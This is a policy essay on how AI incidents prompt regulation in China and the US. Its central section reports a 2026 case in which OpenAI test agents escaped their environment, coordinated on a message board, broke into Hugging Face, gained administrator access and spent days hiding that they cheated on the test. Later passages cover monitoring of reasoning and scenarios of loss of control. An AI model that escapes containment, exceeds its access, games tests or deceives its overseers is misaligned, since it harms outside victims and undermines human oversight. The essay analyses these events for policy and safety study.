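China has regulated AI through separate rules for particular products, several of which responded to a public concern. In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published a long article on delivery riders who sped and ran red lights because the platforms' algorithms kept shortening their delivery times. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, later included protections for workers scheduled by algorithms in its rules on recommendation algorithms, published in January 2022. Its 2023 rules on generative AI followed the release of ChatGPT, a new product rather than an accident. The first draft appeared less than five months after the release, and the rules took effect that August.

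The clearest case of an accident leading to stricter rules is a car crash in China. On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was driving itself at 116 kilometres an hour on an expressway in Anhui province, while its driver was supposed to be supervising. Roadworks had closed the lane. According to data that Xiaomi released on April 1, the car warned of an obstacle, the driver took over, and the car hit a concrete barrier a few seconds after the warning. It caught fire, and three university students died.

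On April 16, about two weeks after Xiaomi's disclosure, the industry ministry called in representatives of nearly 60 car companies. It told them not to advertise driver-assistance features as "autonomous" or "smart" driving, and not to use customers' cars to test and improve these features through remote software updates without approval. The ministry and the market regulator had already tightened requirements on such updates and on misleading claims in a February notice, a month before the crash. The crash gave officials a reason to enforce the notice strictly and in public.

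The limit on advertising addresses one likely cause, that drivers trust these systems too much, but it could not give a driver more time to react to a barrier at that speed. A draft safety standard from September 2025, planned for 2027, would address the problem more directly by setting technical requirements for the systems themselves. The crash also drew attention to door handles, because relatives asked whether the doors had locked the students in. In February 2026 the ministry published a standard that, from 2027, bans handles without a mechanical release. This rule could save people in any burning car, whether a person or a system was driving.

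No comparable scandal in China preceded its rules on human-like chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft in December 2025, when the American lawsuits were well known, and issued the final measures in April 2026, effective from July. The draft was stricter than California's law in some ways. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, compared with three hours for minors in California, and told companies to have a person take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. A government that controls its own legislative timetable can learn from harm in another country, as American regulators could have learned from thalidomide in Germany eight months before they did.

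China still has no general AI law. The State Council listed one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025, though the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October of that year. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. These statements aren't binding, but they suggest that a general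 law could reach the legislature faster after a serious incident, since officials have already promised one.

### What the quick cases share

The table measures speed from the date when the public heard of the event.

| Event | Public disclosure | Rule or order | Time taken | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake nudes at American schools | October 2023 | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | 19 months | Publishing intimate images, and their removal within 48 hours |
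| Cruise collision | October 2023 | Permit suspension | About 3 weeks | One company's driverless cars in California |
| Death of Sewell Setzer | October 2024 | New York law, May 2025; California's SB 243, October 2025 | 7 and 12 months | Suicide procedures and disclosure for companion chatbots |
| Xiaomi crash | April 2025 | Instructions to carmakers | About 2 weeks | Advertising and remote updates of driver assistance |
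| Grok images | Around New Year 2026 | EU ban, in force July 2026 | 7 months (11 until it applied) | AI systems that make sexual images without consent |
| Anthropic's Mythos | April 2026 | Executive order and export controls, June 2026 | About 2 months | Voluntary testing; two weeks of controls on two models |
| Waymo freeway incidents | November 2026 | Freeway restriction | Days | One company's freeway driving in California |

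Identifiable victims mattered most when a legislature had to act. Elliston Berry and Megan Garcia campaigned for the laws that followed, and legislators could hardly vote against them without explaining why. Victims mattered less when a regulator already had the power to act. Waymo's cars hurt nobody on Highway 101, and officials restricted Mythos without waiting for it to hurt anyone.

An existing regulator or law sped up rule changes more than public anger did. California's DMV could alter a permit, and China's industry ministry had issued its notice before the crash. Even the EU's ban, the quickest new statute here apart from New York's, amended a law that already had a list of prohibited practices and a scale of fines. The Take It Down Act, which started with neither a bill nor an obvious regulator, took longest.

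All the quick remedies were also narrow, which kept opposition small. Large platforms could endorse a rule about removing images because it cost them relatively little, and the owners of undressing sites could hardly lobby openly for their business. California's AB 1064 threatened an ordinary product, and the governor vetoed it. The EU delayed its high-risk duties, which would have affected employers, banks and many software companies, in the same law that banned nudification.

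These cases cannot show how often AI incidents lead to rules, because this section includes only incidents that did. Most are also too recent to tell whether the changes will last. The oldest is the Cruise suspension, and Cruise no longer runs a taxi service.

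## The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. No other event has come as close to testing whether a loss-of-control incident leads to binding rules. The breach injured nobody, and no regulator had issued a permit it could suspend, so the case lacked most of what had produced quick rules in earlier AI cases. By early December, several bills on the most powerful models were before Congress, but none had become law.

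### What the models did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, requires a model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it puts on the models its customers use, because it wanted to see the most the test models could do. It intended them to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026), the models found ways to get online and leave messages for one another, then searched other companies' systems for the answers.

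A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later told senators that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 helped break into Hugging Face. Painter said the agents also spent days trying to hide that they were cheating.

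The agents gained nothing from the hacking. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but many carried on for days because they wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found the answer. Some refused to join in and called the hacking unethical. One hesitated over attacking a real company, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to.

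The damage to Hugging Face was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that staff had found no tampering with public models. According to the software company Elastic, the only customer material the agents opened was the answers to ExploitGym and a similar test. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed. The agents ran destructive commands on Hugging Face's cloud services only as simulations.

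But the agents had gained enough access to do much more harm. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, used accounts on four other online services, and took full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test, a different internal model found access that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make itself an administrator.

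### Who knew, and when

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 9 to July 13. Hugging Face detected it, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose models were responsible. A security alert at OpenAI on July 19 started an investigation, and staff linked the alert to the attack the next day. OpenAI told the public on July 21, twelve days after the attack began. Twelve days also passed between Jesse Gelsinger's death and the first newspaper report of it.

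In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its models had escaped from a "highly isolated" test environment. Five weeks later, the full account traced the trouble back to May, when agents in training had begun to leave each other messages and reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed in late May, but the managers who handled an outage on July 5 did not know how significant the agents' behavior was, and their repairs erased the messages accidentally. The tests resumed, and the agents had rebuilt their message board by July 8.

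OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not using it on these tests. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In the Pennsylvania gene therapy trial, too, people inside the institution had seen warning signs while the work went on.

### What OpenAI changed by itself

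OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and took several steps that no law required:

- It deactivated and encrypted the research model, and cut off researchers' access to it.
- It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.
- It now monitors the reasoning of any model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, or more so, whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test.
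- Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.
- It is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

It also let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour and publish their own report.

These changes address the causes of the breach more directly than anything Congress has done. They delayed OpenAI's research, but the company had a commercial reason to accept them. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) argued that the company's handling of the breach would probably affect the share price. However, no other developer has to adopt the changes, and OpenAI can reverse them.

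### From the first bills to the Senate hearing

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, was among the first to react. He called for mandatory independent testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI, told Kahn and Forlini that people he had spoken to in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit". Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face called for more regulation at that point.

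On July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission, the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran brought a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act before the House. It would let the government order a company to shut down a dangerous model. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, cited the breach as a reason for the bill. But the posted draft is dated July 13, three days before anyone outside the two companies and law enforcement is likely to have known of the attack, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out. The bill was already drafted when the news broke, as were the bills before Congress in 1937 and 1962. Lieu wrote that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," and he also had in mind a different emergency, the export controls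 on Anthropic's models in June.

Critics of the Kill Switch Act worried more about who would use the power than about the idea itself. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that the Act would give this power to the Department of Homeland Security, in an administration that had already barred Anthropic from federal use after a political quarrel.

On the same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would put the development of frontier models under federal oversight. It also predated the breach, since its sponsors had taken it from a larger discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that the proposal went from draft to bill in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. The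 larger draft had met opposition in June because it would have overridden state AI laws. The lawyer Charlie Bullock judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that overriding them made an otherwise good framework do more harm than good.

The breach led to one specific proposal for the FRONTIER Act. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, signed a letter on August 10 asking OpenAI to disclose more about what had happened. He then said he wanted the bill to include explicit rules on containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment. He hoped a committee would vote on the bill in September, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As of September 17, no AI bill approved by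 a committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The Senate was busiest in the second week of September. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation, saying that the leading companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. Two days later Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into the breach and sent 16 questions to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The same day Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders also announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, which Casar would sponsor in the House.

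Three other senators, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people familiar with the talks said Coxon's resignation was the main reason for the bill. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that by September 15, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were also pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

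Hawley held his hearing, "Rogue AI", on September 30. He said Altman had declined to appear. Hawley wanted companies to pay for damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told him that some existing laws might apply, but criminal statutes are hard to use against an autonomous system because prosecutors usually have to prove human intent. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, called the recent incidents warning shots.

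A court may answer some of these questions before Congress does. On September 29 an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. The group is asking for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not seeking money. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". If the group wins, the order would apply only to OpenAI, much as the suspension of Cruise's permits applied only to Cruise.

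### The accord and the stronger bills

The White House chose a voluntary approach. On September 29 President Trump signed an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The vice president said the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. On December 3 the government's AI task force and the companies agreed that each company would hire an outside safety auditor by the end of the month, with no penalty for missing the deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Control standards and board reviews have deadlines in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor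 model safety’*).

California has gone further, with two binding laws. By mid-September Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 813, which provides for independent organisations to assess frontier models, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both in 2025, so the breach can at most have helped them pass. Their deadlines do not fall until January 2028 and January 2029.

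The bills in Congress became tougher after the midterm elections in November. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, and then a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) treats these three as the serious proposals, and all three would let the government block a dangerous model. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican. Obernolte has not sponsored the revised FRONTIER Act, although he and Trahan are still talking.

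| Proposal | Main sponsors | First public step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Introduced July 23 | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Introduced July 23 | Revised by Trahan, without Obernolte |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Announced in September | Not law |
| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill | Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R), Thune (R) | Under negotiation in September | Not law |
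| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Outline on November 19 | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Introduced by early December | Not law |

### Why there is no law yet

The most important fact about the breach is probably that nobody was hurt. The parents who campaigned for the chatbot and deepfake laws could describe what had happened to their children, whereas Hugging Face had lost the answers to a hacking test. Some security experts had told journalists for years that politicians would not act until there was a "Three Mile Island for AI". When the Three Mile Island accident happened, a nuclear regulator already existed and could tighten the rules, but no federal agency has comparable authority over frontier models.

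Hugging Face was also an unusual victim, because its chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its help. He concluded that defenders need AI models without restrictions, since American models had refused to help his staff analyse the attack and they had turned to a Chinese one. In August the company's public policy manager did ask for standard rules on disclosing incidents, which is useful support for a bill but puts much less pressure on a senator than a bereaved parent does. The lawsuit came from an advocacy group, not from the company that OpenAI's models had attacked.

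Rivalry with China came up repeatedly at the September hearing. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents operate unchecked. The rivalry gives undecided senators a respectable reason to wait, but by itself it is a weak explanation for the delay, because it did not stop the administration from forcing Anthropic's two best models offline in June.

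The elections left little time for lawmaking. LaCasse called passage before November a remote possibility, and people close to the Klobuchar talks thought theirs was the only bill with a realistic chance. The vote also made waiting more attractive. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and House Democrats were already planning a select committee on AI with the power to demand documents. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

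The AI industry was divided, but its divisions did not clearly block a law. On September 9 OpenAI began lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body that companies would join voluntarily at first. There is no record of opposition like that of the patent medicine makers, who fought the drug bill for years in the 1930s. The dispute over state laws was probably a bigger obstacle. Republicans and companies that want one national rule have less reason to support the three newest bills because none of them overrides stronger state laws.

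The accord may also have reduced the pressure for a statute. After Gelsinger's death, legislators who doubted the need for one could point to what the agencies were already doing. Senators can now point to the task force, although it has less power than the FDA, which could halt a trial. The task force cannot fine a company that fails to hire an auditor.

The lack of a law in December 2026 is weak evidence that one will not come, because only four and a half months have passed since OpenAI's admission. Congress needed just 87 days in the summer of 1962, but a bill had already nearly finished its passage through committee. The 1938 drug law took eight and a half months from disclosure, China's vaccine law eleven and a half, the first binding rule after Gelsinger's death just over a year, and the Take It Down Act nineteen months.

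### Did the breach change minds?

Hashim and colleagues are among those who think that something shifted. Politicians who had said only that somebody should do something about AI were publishing detailed bills a few months later, and they had dropped the override of state laws. Members of Congress have also formed a bipartisan caucus on AI, according to the headline of Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). OpenAI did not call for regulation in July, but by September it was lobbying for mandatory rules.

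Others can reasonably argue that the breach changed little in Washington. Bullock dates the "remarkable shift" in the debate to April, three months before the breach, when Anthropic announced its model Mythos. The Kill Switch and FRONTIER bills had been drafted before anyone in Congress heard of the attack, and the most promising Senate talks in September owed more to a resignation than to the breach. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, said in July that the breach might not prompt regulation on its own, but that it came soon after Mythos and pointed the same way. His view fits the finding that repeated events change policy where a single one often fails. The short gap between the two events also makes the breach's own effect hard to separate.

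Opinion polls do not show whether the breach changed public support for AI regulation, because neither of the two cited here comes with comparable figures from another date. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91 per cent of Americans said the country should set safety guardrails for AI and 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy organisation, in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed way to shut powerful systems down. That figure appeared two days after OpenAI's admission, so the poll probably measured opinion from before most people had heard of the breach. If support was already that high, few voters were left to persuade, but the breach could still change how urgently members of Congress treated a rule that most of their voters already wanted.

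## Which kinds of AI incident would bring reform

The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, and Congress has not passed a law in response. A worse incident might get a different response. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that the chief executive of an AI company had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case because it would get governments to regulate. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell says that in the executive's other scenario, governments do not step in.

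People who work on AI safety have argued for years about whether a disaster would bring reform. The hopeful view depends on four claims: that a disaster will happen while there is still time to respond, that people will accept AI as the cause, that their anger will lead to binding rules, and that the rules will restrain the dangerous work. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer lc argued in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022) that AI research would nearly shut down if the media could pin millions of deaths on a big company's laboratory. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to frontier AI development, advise against counting on a disaster to bring reform.

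### Will a disaster come in time?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any disaster that leaves time to respond would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. Even lc doubted that an AI able to kill millions would stop at that number.

*Preparing for a Warning Shot*, an essay written before the Hugging Face breach, gives two reasons to expect earlier and smaller failures. Developers replace their models often, so a model might act rashly before it is replaced. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one might start something it cannot finish. OpenAI's agents fit the second description, since they could break into a company's servers but misunderstood how the test would score them. Early failures now look much more likely than they did in 2022,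 but that doesn't mean one of them will be bad enough to anger the public.

Loss of control might also have no obvious date. Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, interviewed in the institute's *Q&A* (2026), expect it to come gradually and then suddenly. If so, the sudden part could come too late to serve as a warning.

### Proving that AI was the cause

In the disaster lc imagines, a big technology company sells an AI agent, customers put it into infrastructure and military equipment, and copies of it openly kill large numbers of people. Blame is easy to assign because everyone knows whose product it was. Donald Hobson replied with a case where blame is harder to assign, in which a nuclear warhead explodes in a city. Some experts blame an AI that hacked the controls, while others blame human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later there is fairly convincing evidence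 that an AI did it, but the explosion is no longer news and nobody knows which AI it was.

A pandemic would be like Hobson's case. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay that grades possible disasters by how well they would work as warnings, notes that scientists still dispute the origin of Covid-19. A germ designed with AI help might look no different from a natural one. The AI company's records could settle the matter, but companies don't keep every conversation and might prefer to hide the misuse. A careful attacker could also spread the questions over several accounts, or run an open model privately.

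Cyberattacks leave better evidence of AI use. When hackers breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, their code changed so fast that it showed they were using AI. But as of mid-2026, nobody had confirmed whether AI played a part in the July 2026 attack on water utilities in Minnesota.

Reform is also more likely if one company is responsible. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) contrasts driverless cars with deepfakes. Uber suspended its tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, but the industry showed no comparable restraint after new image generators were released. The paper attributes this difference to the fact that regulators and bad publicity can put pressure on a car company but not on thousands of anonymous users. The Grok scandal supports this explanation, because regulators opened investigations within weeks once a single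 company's chatbot was producing the deepfakes.

Legislators sometimes act before there is proof that AI caused a harm. California passed its chatbot law before any court had decided what caused the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Political action often requires only that most people believe AI was responsible. Proof matters more when a powerful company or government offers another explanation.

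### Three Mile Island and Covid-19

Three Mile Island is the best example for lc's side. Nuclear experts had dismissed activists' warnings of a meltdown, and then a reactor there partly melted down. According to lc, activists then got nuclear power regulated so heavily that new plants no longer made economic sense, even though no deaths were conclusively linked to the accident.

Public opinion did turn against nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that support among Americans for building nuclear plants fell from about 60 per cent to about 45 per cent immediately after the accident, while opposition rose from about 30 per cent to about 45 per cent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that nearly two-thirds opposed expansion by 1984, and warns that an AI disaster could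 set back American AI in a similar way.

The American nuclear industry was already in trouble before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Reactor orders fell from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, point out that 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, though it may have hastened the decline. AI companies are growing quickly, so they could resist regulation much harder after an incident.

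The stricter nuclear regulation that followed Three Mile Island has not been secure either. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, enforcement grew after the accident until a Republican Congress attacked it in the 1990s. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a reform of the nuclear regulator. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, say that officials justify regulators' loss of independence partly by citing the race to develop AI.

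Sceptics prefer the example of Covid-19. Biosecurity experts had warned for years that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic, and after 2020 many people thought one had. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares observed in August 2025 that gain-of-function research continued around the world with few restrictions. In reply, lc argues that most people regarded the pandemic as natural, so there was no company or industry to punish. That may explain the weak response, but it also shows that the hope that an incident would bring reform depends heavily on proof of the cause.

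In July 2026 the United States banned funding for certain pathogen experiments. This weakens the sceptics' example, because Covid-19 did eventually contribute to a strict rule. But the rule came six and a half years after the outbreak, covers only federally supported work and binds only one country. If AI continues to improve at its present speed, a reform that takes six years would come too late to be useful.

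Some members of Congress argue against waiting for a disaster, as Representative Don Beyer did in September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that a researcher's public warning was the immediate prompt for many of that month's proposals. But neither Trump nor congressional leaders hurried to act on the resulting bills, as ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported.

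### Repeated small incidents

A series of small incidents could reduce resistance to regulation, or it could make people stop paying attention. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to stop paying attention. By 2025 models had cheated on coding tasks, lied to testers and tried to escape from servers in laboratory tests, and the public had mostly been unconcerned. People could explain away each case, for example by saying that the test was artificial or the model was only playing a role. A slightly better escape attempt the following year would then seem familiar.

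*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* finds that people have grown used to armed machines in the same way. Drones dropped tear gas on crowds in 2018 and 2024, and the anger stayed regional. Robots have captured a Russian position in Ukraine without infantry, and most coverage treated this as defence industry news.

The evidence since July 2026 points the other way, at least among officials. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. The State Department processed none of the applications. This was far less serious than the Hugging Face breach, yet the White House soon told developers to disclose such incidents immediately, and within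 days a task force put an official in charge of a reporting process.

The earlier breach probably made officials quicker to react, but this incident also differed in that the model had used a government website and a task force that did not exist in July needed work. As incidents accumulate, newspapers may lose interest in escaped agents while the officials who receive the reports become more worried. That would favour rules that an agency can make by itself over laws that need public pressure.

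### Testing the checklist on three past cases

Studies of past shocks suggest that five features favour reform: visible victims, suddenness, a clear culprit, a ready draft, and weak or divided opposition. The test below checks how well these features explain real events before they are applied to imaginary ones. Each feature earns one point, or half a point if it is only partly present. A score of four or more predicts a new law within about a year, two to three and a half predicts a narrow order or rule, and anything lower predicts nothing binding.

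| Case | Score | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 2½ | A narrow order or rule | A reorganised regulator and wide new rules on training and emergency planning |
| Jesse Gelsinger's death, 1999 | 4 | A new law within about a year | No law, but a new funding condition after just over a year |
| Changchun Changsheng's vaccines, 2018 | 4 | A new law within about a year | A new law after eleven and a half months |

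The checklist was right only about the Chinese case, and even there one of its features, a bill waiting to be passed, turned out not to matter. Nobody had a vaccine bill ready, but the legislature passed one on time because the Party leadership had promised it.

Three Mile Island scored low on the checklist because it had no identifiable victims and the nuclear industry was well organised. But the checklist leaves out what people already feared. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, had opened less than two weeks before the accident. Officials also contradicted one another. A plant spokesman said there was no risk of a meltdown, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission soon said there was.

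Gelsinger's case scored high on the checklist, but agencies could act without Congress, as they could after Three Mile Island. The checklist should therefore also cover who already has the power to respond. An agency with authority can issue orders quickly, but those orders may take the place of a law.

Three cases are a very small test, and anyone who scores them today knows how they ended. Applying the same scoring to AI can show which incidents are more likely to bring reform, but it cannot give reliable probabilities.

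### Six hypothetical incidents

The table applies the corrected checklist to six imaginary incidents. All the scores and forecasts are the author's judgement. They assume the laws and politics of December 2026 and cover the year after the public learns of the incident. For China, a draft counts as ready if a ministry could already issue the rule.

| Incident | United States: score | United States: likely result | China: score | China: likely result |
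|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child's death tied to a chatbot | 4½ | More state laws, and a fair chance of a federal one | 5 | Orders to the company within weeks, then stricter rules |
| An AI-run attack that shuts hospitals or banks | 3½ | Security orders to hospitals and banks within weeks, with few duties for AI developers | 4½ | Immediate orders and heavier penalties, with little public detail |
| An escaped agent that does costly damage but kills nobody | 3½ | Action against one company, and about an even chance of a federal law | 3½ | Quick withdrawal of the system, and perhaps faster work on a general AI law |
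| A mass-casualty biological attack with AI help | 4 | Emergency laws on germs and DNA orders, and AI rules if the link is clear | 4 | Emergency controls on laboratories, AI services and information |
| Slow, spread-out harm such as job loss | 1 | Hearings and perhaps some aid, but no limit on AI | 1½ | Official guidance, with a narrow rule possible later |
| A serious internal incident that a company conceals | 0 while hidden, 3½ once exposed | Nothing until exposure, then a duty to report | 0 while hidden, 3½ once exposed | A quiet penalty, and a public rule only if reporters expose it |

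A child's death is the incident most likely to bring reform in both countries. In the United States, bereaved parents can campaign, and legislators can copy California's law. It loses half a point in the United States because opposition grows quickly when a bill would keep children off a popular product. China's internet regulator has had rules on human-like chatbots in force since July 2026, so it would only need to enforce or tighten them.

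An attack on hospitals or banks would bring quick action, but probably not on AI. In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for petrol. Within three weeks federal officials ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks, and the following March Congress passed a wider reporting law for critical infrastructure. Both measures put duties on the kinds of companies that criminals attack, because the criminals were out of reach. A failing bank would increase the pressure, since panic could spread within hours. At the conference panel that Bracy describes, Gill Whitehead recalled that Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed within 48 hours, and thought people would lose trust in institutions and governments more than in AI.

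An agent that escaped and cost companies a billion dollars would be a larger version of the Hugging Face breach. One precedent is the worm that spread through the early internet in 1988, further than its author had intended. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* says it led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, a group of experts who help when networks are under attack. No major new statute on network security followed soon afterwards. A federal law is more likely now because several bills are ready. Much would depend on who suffered the damage. An airline with stranded passengers would sue and testify, whereas Hugging Face thanked OpenAI for its help.

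A biological attack would cause the most fear, and Congress would act within weeks or months, as it did after the anthrax letters. It would probably start with laboratories and companies that make DNA to order, since the health agencies know how to regulate them and a bill to make DNA companies screen their orders was before Congress in 2026. Congress would target AI developers only if investigators found the attacker's conversations with a model. In a severe pandemic, the government could also be too busy with the sick to deal with AI, while companies continued to develop it.

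Job loss scores worst because it has no date or single culprit, and millions of people benefit from it. It also resembles the problems that Downs expected the public to tire of. Journalism can sometimes draw public attention to a slow harm, as the Chinese magazine article about delivery riders did. But the rules that followed dealt with how algorithms schedule workers, and a government would find it much harder to forbid companies to replace workers. American voters could still make job losses an election issue, which might matter more than any single event.

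An incident cannot bring reform while it stays concealed. In China, Mei's death led to little more than a small fine until reporters exposed it. Kahn and Forlini quote Peter Wallich, a former adviser at Britain's AI Security Institute, who says that most existing AI regulation does not cover models that companies use only internally. Once the facts leak, the concealment becomes a scandal too, as Cruise found in California. An exposed cover-up mostly invites rules on disclosure, even if the original danger lay in how the company trained or contained its models.

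### When alarm leads to looser rules or secrecy

Alarm can also lead governments to promote AI development. The Soviet satellite Sputnik frightened Americans in 1957, and Congress responded by creating NASA and spending heavily on science education. Rob Bensinger, replying to lc, thought a warning shot could plausibly slow AI development or speed it up. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist tricking a model into helping to make a bioweapon, after which the companies say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

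A milder form of this argument followed the Hugging Face breach. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Kahn and Forlini that American policy should support open models that can compete with Chinese ones, since American models had refused to help Hugging Face's defenders. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models instead, and said governments would then owe companies protection. Both positions have merit, because open models helped Hugging Face in July but anyone can remove their safeguards, which is a serious problem if a user wants to make a weapon.

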